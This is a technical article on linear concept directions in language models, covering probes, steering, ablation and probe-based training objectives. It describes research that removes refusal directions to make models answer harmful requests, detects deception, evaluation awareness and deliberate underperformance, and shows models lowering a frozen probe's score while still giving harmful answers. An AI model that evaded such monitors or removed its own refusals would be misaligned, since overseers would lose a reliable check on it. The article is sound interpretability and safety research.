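# Training Language Models on Linear Concept Directions

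## What a concept direction is and how it can enter training

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal state that tracks a concept such as refusal, honesty or toxicity. The further the state lies along the vector, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers mostly use concept directions on finished models. They measure how far the state lies along the direction to catch a behaviour early, or they push the state along it to make the behaviour more or less likely. Some now use directions during training, as part of what the training optimizes. How they found the direction and where it enters the training strongly affect whether this produces the intended behaviour or only something that usually accompanies it.

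A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model has learned for it. Every layer adds to that vector the output of an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The residual stream is the running vector that all layers read from and add to. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written h below. In Llama 3.3 70B, h is a list of 8,192 numbers. Because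 layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

Early work looked for concepts in single neurons, each of which is one entry in a model's activation vector. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) take the more general view that a concept may correspond to a weighted combination of many neurons, which is a direction in activation space. How well safety concepts fit this view is a separate question.

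### Finding a direction

Both common recipes start from two sets of contrasting examples, one with the concept and one without. The simpler recipe averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which gave them many candidate vectors. They then kept the candidate that best removed refusal when subtracted out of the activations and best induced refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour.

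The other recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of activation values:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and logistic regression finds the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels most probable. The weight vector w serves as the direction. The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. A common score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

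The difference in means and a logistic probe often give different directions, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark explain and a two-dimensional example can show. Suppose truth lies along t = (1, 0) and another feature, such as how familiar a sentence sounds, lies along f = (0.6, 0.8), so that the two directions overlap. Each activation is h = a·t + b·f, where a is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and b varies widely and independently of truth. The b terms average out, so the difference in means is 2t, which points exactly along the truth direction. But projecting an activation onto t gives t·h = a + 0.6b, so variation in familiarity adds noise. A logistic probe removes this noise by using weights at right angles to f, namely w = (0.8, −0.6), which give w·h = 0.8a and separate true statements from false ones perfectly. However, w points 37 degrees away from t. Because w = 1.25t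 − 0.75f, adding it to an activation makes the statement register as both truer and less familiar.

A direction that is better at detecting a concept can therefore be worse at steering the model. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that adding the difference in means to the activations of negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. Because the theorem covers only activations, they also tested behaviour on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat the classifier's vector for all seven behaviours they tried, with accuracy of 90% against 80% for refusal and 80% against 36% for claims of self-awareness. In free-form answers, however, the classifier's vector did better on three of the seven. The steering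 effect was strongest when they took the vector from the residual stream at a middle layer, as most later work also does.

Both recipes find whatever feature separates the two sets of examples. That feature may be a superficial correlate, which accompanies the concept in the examples but is something else. Among Marks and Tegmark's statements that place a city in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a probe for "probable" would look like a probe for "true". When the statements were negated with "not", the correlation was −0.63.

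### Reading, steering and ablating

Once we have v, we can use it in three ways. In the formulas for the first and third, v has unit length.

- Reading: v·h. This dot product is the projection, a single number for how far the activation extends along v.
- Steering: h ← h + αv. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α suppresses the concept.
- Ablation: h ← h − (h·v)v. This removes the component along v and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

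Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran all three on one behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B. The model received 100 requests whose framing was mildly at odds with its values, such as a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a far smaller model that had produced none of these replies, so part of the accuracy came from the prompts themselves, some of which were plainly more ambiguous than others.

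Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means at layer 40 on half of the requests and used it to steer the model on the other half. The share of clarifying questions was 0% at α = −12, 40% without steering, and 86% at α = +12. These are large pushes, since a typical activation at that layer has a length of about 12. Ablating the direction at all 80 layers cut the clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Ablating a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. So most of the behaviour depends on this direction, though some of it survives by another path.

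Two probes can be about equally accurate and still define quite different training targets. In the same experiment, Jalal-Kamali also fitted a regression-based direction, which separated the groups on unseen requests about as well as the mean difference did (AUC of 0.96 and 0.91 on the two halves, against 0.89 and 0.96). But the regression directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.82 for the mean differences.

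Ablating a probe's direction does not always remove the concept it detects. In the two-dimensional example, removing t leaves nothing that depends on truth, but removing the probe's w leaves (b + 0.6a)·f, which still depends on the truth value a. A similar effect may explain a result in *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studied ablation at a model's last layer and found that the direction that discriminated best was the least effective one to ablate. Zero is also not always the neutral value for a component, and the same paper describes a variant that resets the component to its average on harmless prompts.

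A neuron or direction is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts, so intervening on it affects all of them. For example, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), ablating a direction at a single layer wiped out other classes along with the intended one and badly damaged the model's ability to predict text.

It is still unclear why adding a vector works as well as it does. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering shifts the model's prior belief in a concept, while examples in the prompt act as evidence for it.

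### How training changes a model

Unlike anything described so far, training changes the model's weights, which are the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. A loss function turns the model's performance on a batch of data into a single number, and an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to lower that number. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that is already capable. In its simplest form, the data are example answers, and the loss falls as the model gives those answers a higher probability.

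In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring function gives each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The second term is the KL penalty. In practice it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the model's own answers, so it grows when π assigns high probability to text that is improbable under π₀. A larger β keeps the two models closer together. The penalty compares only output probabilities, so activations can change a lot without increasing it if the text stays similar.

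Preference training works from pairs of answers, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The best-known version, direct preference optimization or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples, and minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Each bracket measures how far the model has moved from the reference on one answer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two brackets, and it falls as that gap shifts in favor of the chosen answer. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both answers can drop, with the rejected answer's dropping faster.

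### Four routes into training

A concept direction can enter training at four places. The places differ in which change to the model lowers the loss, and this difference explains much of what later goes right or wrong.

1. A penalty in the loss. The designer adds a term such as λ(v·h)² to the ordinary loss, with λ for its weight. The term falls when the layers up to the one in question write less along v. It has no direct hold on later layers or on the text, so any change in behaviour has to follow from the change in activations.

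2. A steered state as the target for the weights. A frozen copy of the model runs with steering, and the student learns to match it without steering, for instance by minimising ‖h − (h₀ + αv)‖², where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation. The target can also be the steered copy's output probabilities, in which case weights anywhere in the network may change. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes work from 2025 that turned a steering intervention into a lasting change of behaviour in this way.

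3. Steering or ablation while the model trains. The loss is the ordinary one, but the model computes its answers with v added or removed. What lowers the loss is whatever the data still require given that intervention. Lambert describes the counterintuitive use: add the vector for an *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning. The vector already supplies the trait that the data would otherwise teach, so the weights have less reason to move towards it, and the designer removes the vector afterwards.

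4. A reward or a preference label. A probe scores each answer, and the score becomes the reward, or decides which of two answers counts as chosen for DPO. Now the loss falls when the model writes text that scores well. If the probe reads the student's own activations, a shift in those activations can raise the score too. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, closed that path by running their reward probes on the frozen base model, so that the student could influence its reward only through what it wrote. (Their probes use attention over many tokens, and so are somewhat richer than a single direction.)

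Whichever route they take, designers must decide how to handle the direction as training changes the model. A frozen probe keeps its weights fixed during training. But training may change where or how the activations represent the concept, which is called direction drift, and the frozen probe then measures the old representation. A refitted probe is a new probe fitted to the model's activations during or after training. A held-out probe is kept out of training and used only to check the result.

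### The appeal, and Goodhart's law

Training on a concept direction is attractive partly for practical reasons. Steering requires access to the activations every time the model runs, and it applies the same push whether or not it is needed. Im and Li found that adding the mean-difference vector for refusal lowered the probability of the right answer by 34 percentage points on average on questions where the model already favoured that answer. A trained model needs no intervention at run time, and it could in principle learn when the behaviour is appropriate. Lambert also reports that fine-tuning has outperformed steering for shaping a model's character.

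The other part is the supply of feedback. A program can check a sum, but checking the factual claims in a long answer takes a person or a strong model with a search engine. Language models often represent a concept internally even when they cannot state it accurately, and a probe can turn that representation into a score at almost no cost. Prasad and colleagues, who trained a model to correct its own false claims, estimate that their probe rewards are about 90 times cheaper per graded correction than the grader the probes imitated, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

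The basic worry is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, the model gets better at the measured thing, even on new examples, while the thing its designers wanted improves for a time and then gets worse. A concept direction is such a regularity. For example, the link between v·h and honesty held in a model that nobody had trained to produce high values of v·h, but training now pushes v·h up whether or not honesty rises with it. Models can sometimes learn to satisfy an internal detector without changing their behaviour, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether to train on internals at all.

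## Whether a safety concept is one direction

Training on a concept direction makes sense only if the concept has a direction. The usual reason for thinking so is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write as

h ≈ Wz

Here z lists the strength of every concept in the text, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of W is the direction of one concept, so an activation is a sum of concept directions, each scaled by its concept's strength. The earlier example with truth and familiarity, h = a·t + b·f, has this form.

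People often run together three claims about a concept and its direction:

1. The concept is readable: some weighted sum of activation values tells us whether it is present.
2. The concept is steerable: moving the activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour.
3. The direction is complete: nothing else in the activations carries the concept, so removing the direction removes the concept.

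Monitoring requires only that a concept be readable, but most training objectives require more. If the concept is readable but not steerable along v, a penalty on v·h can fall to zero without changing the text the model writes. If v is incomplete, the behaviour can persist along another direction. A reward from a probe on a frozen model is a partial exception, but the probe must be accurate on text unlike its training data.

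### Superposition and the arithmetic of overlap

The activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, so at most 8,192 directions in them can be perpendicular to one another. A model of human writing could plausibly use far more concepts than that. A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This can work because any one text involves few of the concepts, so they interfere little with one another.

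Superposition also means that a model may represent a concept linearly, by adding a fixed direction whenever the concept is present, even though no linear probe can recover it reliably. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000 (both figures leave out constant factors). Many language models have a number of dimensions between these two figures. The calculation is about recovering every concept at once, though, and a few important concepts may well have cleaner directions than the rest.

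The side effects of overlap are easy to compute. Take two unit-length directions u and v whose cosine is 0.3, and steer by 5 units along v:

u·(h + 5v) = u·h + 5(u·v) = u·h + 1.5

The reading along u rises by 1.5, whatever h was. How much this matters depends on how far apart texts with and without u's concept usually are along u. If that gap is 2, the push unintentionally covers three quarters of it.

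Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the same push would move the other reading by about 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore not a coincidence. Either the model stores the two concepts in similar directions, or the methods for finding the directions picked up a component common to both. Low cosines can be just as informative when the directions are supposed to represent the same concept. Ten toxicity probes discussed later, under rewards, have an average cosine of 0.25 with one another.

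Ablating a direction affects an overlapping direction much less than adding it does. Suppose u and v are unit vectors with cosine 0.3. If h = 5u, removing the component along v gives 5u − 1.5v, which lowers the reading along u only from 5 to 4.55. This 9% drop is the square of the cosine, whereas adding a multiple of v changes the reading along u by 30% of the amount added. Two overlapping directions can therefore look interchangeable in experiments that add them but quite distinct in experiments that remove them.

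### Refusal

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one vector that affected refusal. Ablating it sharply reduced refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

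That answer illustrates a limitation that the paper acknowledges. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector may represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Removing it barely changed most benchmark scores, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each of the five families. TruthfulQA includes questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

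*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results, both from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They also found that a model could still represent a request as harmful when its refusal was suppressed. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal.

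In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tried to count how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as one adds directions up to t and then levels off. Control must include both inducing and suppressing the behaviour, and a response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

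The paper compares two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, it contrasts 200 harmful prompts with harmless ones. For what it calls general refusal, it contrasts answers that refuse harmless questions with answers that comply. From each set of differences, it builds subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions using three standard methods (K-means, principal components and singular vectors). It then tests adding these subspaces on 50 harmless questions and ablating them on 50 prompts in each of four settings, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Some of the ablation prompts include an instruction to refuse every request.

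One dimension was enough to steer safety refusal on both models, and adding more helped little. The direction was not unique, since all three methods found a working one for Qwen and two did for Llama. Even five dimensions did not reliably control general refusal. On Llama, ablation had little effect in any of the four settings. On Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent. The safety subspace also did little to suppress general refusal.

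The experiment's design may partly explain the difference between safety refusal and general refusal. Wang and colleagues took the safety direction from the end of a prompt, before any answer, and the general direction from the end of a finished answer, where the model has already refused or complied. Also, when a model is instructed to refuse everything, that instruction remains in its context after an ablation and can still affect its answers. So general refusal may have many dimensions, or their method may have missed the few that matter. This does not affect their finding about safety refusal, though that finding comes from two fairly small models.

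In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusal more finely, into 11 categories that include hate speech, professional advice, requests missing information, and requests that treat the model as human. They computed a mean difference for each category. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

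Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on Gemma's refusal rate. On a set of prompts constructed so that Gemma refused 50% of them, each direction raised refusal to at least 92% for harmful prompts and at least 93% for harmless ones. The responses differed in manner, though: the direction for humanising requests produced responses stressing that Gemma is not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion.

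Ablation gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model answered once a direction was gone. They also tried a mixed direction, which they computed from prompts of all 11 categories:

| Model | Range over the 11 single-category directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
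| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

Overlap between the directions explains part of this. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, adding one of them moves every other reading by half as much as its own, which is a large change at high strength. But ablating one removes only 25% of another's reading. The average of all 11 has a cosine of 0.74 with each, so ablating it removes 55%. A single direction can therefore produce most of the effect, provided the examples used to find it cover every kind of refusal that matters. For a training objective, the choice of examples may matter as much as the choice of method.

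Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what safety training itself changes, which none of the experiments above did. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and split the change into perpendicular directions ordered by size. In the first ten layers, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change. By about layer 20, the change was spread across several directions.

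The largest direction predicted refusal, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the model's learned refusals. Smaller directions tracked features of the disguise. One responded to words like "imagine" and "fictional" and worked against refusal, and another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Removing the sixth-largest direction at layer 14 made the model stop refusing one family of disguised prompts while it still refused the others. Pan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary refusal probe adds many such signals together. If so, ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse through several directions at once, and an objective that targets only the probe's direction would train something narrower.

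### Truthfulness and deception

A single direction describes truthfulness less well than it describes safety refusal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe scored an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four.

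The same probes did barely better than guessing on two other tests, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model answers a science question and then changes its answer to suit a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the request. However, one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction did exist, and training on narrower data had not recovered it.

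Ying and colleagues also found more than one general truth direction. After finding the first, they projected it out, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, were accurate across domains. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked well in one domain and hardly at all elsewhere. So no single direction captures all the information about truth, and a penalty that removed the information along one direction would leave truth readable along others.

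The directions that worked as detectors across the most domains were also not the best for steering. When the researchers pushed Llama along a domain-specific direction, it favoured right answers over wrong ones more strongly than before. Pushing it along the domain-general direction had a small effect the other way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on honesty in general, because they would want a direction that works across domains.

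Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe for one domain would work in another from a modified cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

(a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The formula explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This makes sense because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. The result also strengthens the earlier warning that two good probes can be quite different training targets. Even when their readings on existing text are highly correlated, pushing activations along one probe's direction may not change the other probe's reading.

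Deception also seems to have separable parts. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) tested "persona" directions, obtained by having a model play deceptive and honest roles and subtracting the averages. The test data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it does know. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using the activations.

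Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all with the same wording: "I do not know the answer." The three main persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions on the Llama and Qwen models. They reached only the edge of the random range on Gemma, and one of them clearly beat it on Mistral. The persona directions had mostly been tracking the wording of replies.

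A separate knowledge direction did somewhat better. The researchers took 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 that nobody could answer, put the same scripted denial after each, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The best of the six detectors tested at a strict threshold, which allowed them to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, still caught less than half of the lies. So even the claim that deception is readable holds only in some settings.

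Superposition offers one explanation for failures like these. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in a probe's training data, the probe can do well by relying partly on concept 2, but it then makes errors when concept 1 appears with concept 3 instead. Barin-Pacela and colleagues recreated this situation in synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. On new combinations, with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe reached 0.83 accuracy. A nonlinear method that had learned the concept directions reached 0.92, and one that was given the true directions reached about 0.97.

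The same test was not possible on natural text, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts. On ordinary text classification with Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe was almost as good as the nonlinear method (95.6% against 95.8%). How badly probes on natural text fail on new combinations is still unknown. This matters for training because an objective that suppresses one concept and preserves others creates combinations that the original model rarely produced.

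### Reading compared with steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two abilities, detection and steering. It gave each method 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts and tested it on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured detection by AUC on unseen text. For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

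| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect the concept almost equally well, but their steering results differ more than fivefold. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The two rows for this method show that choosing the direction that best detected the concept raised the AUC by 0.22 but made steering slightly worse. A probe for correct answers, discussed later, also detects them well but does not steer the model.

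ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Training lowers the language model's loss on text that expresses the concept, while adding the direction to the activations in proportion to how strongly it detects the concept in the text. This suggests that a direction meant to change behaviour should be chosen partly for its effect on behaviour. However, training a vector only to make such text more probable was not enough. That vector detected concepts well (0.912) but had the lowest steering score (0.026).

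These concepts are mostly topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and were easy to detect: a classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914. Steering towards a topic may differ from steering towards honesty. All of the fine-tuning methods, which scored between 0.615 and 0.741, also beat steering with a fixed vector. That is encouraging for putting concepts into the weights, though these methods trained on example text and didn't use a concept direction as a target.

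In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap for a safety concept. They found a probe direction in Llama 3.3 70B that distinguishes test prompts from real use with an AUC of 0.816. They then told the model to underperform on purpose, which cut its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was in real use recovered 83%.

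But the steering was weak. Nguyen and colleagues scaled their vectors to unit length and multiplied them by at most 1.0, whereas Jalal-Kamali, steering the same model at a later layer, needed pushes of 12 for a large effect. The result may therefore be due more to the weak steering than to the direction. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%, so not all of that effect came from the concept.

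Average scores also hide considerable variation between individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the preference for the target behaviour on average, but it moved 29% to 43% of samples the wrong way, depending on the style of prompt used to make the vector. In the six least steerable datasets, it moved about half the wrong way. This can happen if, for example, the activation differences point one way for two thirds of the examples and the opposite way for the rest. The average still points the majority's way, so adding it moves the other third in the wrong direction.

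Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to tell in advance. Using 36 sets of two-choice questions on Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun found two measures that predict reliable steering:

- Directional agreement. For each pair of training examples, take the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour, and compute its cosine with the average difference. Steering is more reliable when these cosines are high.
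- Separability. Project both groups onto the steering vector and divide the distance between their averages by their spread. Steering is more reliable when the groups overlap little.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors made from seven styles of prompt pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the particular vector. Both measures need only the activations used to compute the vector, so a designer could check them with little compute before training on it.

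*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into next-token probabilities, to predict which concepts and layers will respond to steering. Across 24 concept families and five models, it distinguishes concepts that a mean difference can steer, concepts that need a nonlinear method, and concepts that no method can steer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) shows that steering outcomes are sensitive to the method, model, prompt, concept and strength. The concept doesn't appear if the push is too weak, and the model stops addressing the prompt coherently if it is too strong.

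### Pushing along one direction for thousands of steps

Small changes accumulate during training, whereas someone who steers a finished model chooses the strength once and can lower it if the output looks wrong. If each training step raises the average reading along v by 0.001, then 5,000 steps raise it by 5, and the reading along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to v rises by 1.5. At the cosines that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal, the rise would be 2 to 3. A penalty on (v·h)² stops pushing when the reading reaches zero, but a reward that grows with v·h has no stopping point, so only the KL penalty or some other term limits the increase.

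The gradient of λ(v·h)² with respect to the activation is 2λ(v·h)v, which points exactly along v or against it. The push on the activation therefore includes the full overlap with u. Unlike steering with v, however, training can learn to move the activation in a slightly different direction. Moving along v − 0.3u changes the reading along v and leaves the reading along u unchanged. Changing v's reading by 5 this way requires moving the activation 5.24 units instead of 5, which is only about 5% farther.

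Training takes this detour only if the loss favours it, and the ordinary loss and the KL penalty do so only on prompts where a change along u shows up in the text. If u is a refusal direction and the training data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the loss protects refusal, and the damage appears only when somebody tests for it. A later section describes a vector for hallucination that changes refusal when used in training. A direct remedy is to include prompts that involve neighbouring concepts, if the designer can guess which concepts those are. Measuring the cosines between v and a set of known directions beforehand would help.

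Pushing activations far along a direction can also take them outside the region where anyone has tested it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that in a model with realistic random weights, adding a random vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce, and reports that this carries over to trained models. A probe's reading on such activations is an extrapolation. Training differs from adding a vector in that it changes the weights, and therefore which activations prompts can produce. After enough training steps, prompts alone may produce activations in a region where the probe had no training examples.

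If one direction is incomplete, a model could be trained on several at once, such as the five truth directions that Ying and colleagues found or the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found. This would leave fewer ways for a behaviour to survive training, but each added direction also overlaps with other things the model needs. Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five dimensions in Qwen began to make its responses incoherent, even for safety refusal, where ablating one had been enough.

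## Penalising a direction in the loss

The most direct way to train on a concept direction is to add a probe's output to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·p(h), where p(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, p(h) is the probability that a linear probe assigns to an unwanted concept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the simplest version the probe is frozen, so only changes to the model can lower p(h). *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used this loss to fine-tune a small model on toxic comments. Afterwards, 35% of the model's replies were toxic, compared with 38% without the penalty.

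### The gradient and the easiest way to satisfy it

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is w. The gradient of the penalty is therefore

∂(λp)/∂h = λ·p(1 − p)·w

Training moves activations against the gradient, along −w. The formula doesn't include the text the model writes. A given drop in the reading w·h therefore reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the model has stopped composing something harmful or its early layers now add less along w regardless of the text's subject.

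Suppose that w has length 1 and b = 0. Readings average +2 on harmful texts and −2 on benign texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe gives p = 0.88 at the harmful average and p = 0.12 at the benign one. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 at both, so a penalty computed on all the text pushes benign activations down as strongly as harmful ones.

If every reading drops by 5, the harmful average goes from +2 to −3, and its score goes from 0.88 to 0.05. The share of harmful texts that the probe flags falls from 98% to about 0.1%. Yet the two groups' averages are still 4 apart, and the AUC is still 0.998 because it depends only on the order of the readings. The model can produce this shift by adding the fixed vector −5w at every token. If the later layers learn to compensate for it, the model writes the same harmful text as before, and the shift adds nothing to a KL penalty. To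 stop writing harmful text, the model would have to treat some prompts differently from others, which is probably harder to learn than adding a constant vector.

Because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, the gradient with respect to the reading is only about a fortieth as large at a reading of 6 as at a reading of 2, so the clearest cases change least. A hinge loss, max(0, m + w·h + b), keeps this gradient constant until the reading is below the threshold by a margin m, where it drops to zero, but a shift satisfies this loss just as easily. The squared penalty λ(v·h)² is harder to satisfy with a shift, because any shift increases the penalty when it is applied to both groups in the example. It falls only when the readings shrink towards zero, which brings the two groups together and destroys the signal that a monitor would use.

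### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues observed this kind of shift in real models (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 2026). They started from two chat models that answer most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal direction. They trained a probe on answers labelled safe or unsafe and used it at layer 19 to score every token of the model's own answers.

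Training adjusted a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's existing weights, for only 50 steps. At each step the model answered 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, and the loss combined a hinge penalty on the probe's scores with a KL penalty. The KL penalty covered only ordinary, benign exchanges, so it did not penalise changes in the model's replies to harmful requests.

Libon and colleagues tried three ways of handling the probe: freezing it, or after each update either training it a little further on the model's new activations or fitting a new one from scratch. They also tried replacing the linear probe with a "polytope" of 16 probes applied to the output of a small non-linear network, which counts an activation as harmful if any of the 16 flags it.

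The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 dangerous requests were. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much usable help it gave. For each run, the researchers picked the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Probe during training | Mistral, linear | Mistral, polytope | Llama, linear | Llama, polytope |
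|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The probe's readings for harmful and benign text had dropped together, within about five steps on Llama, and the KL penalty did not prevent this.

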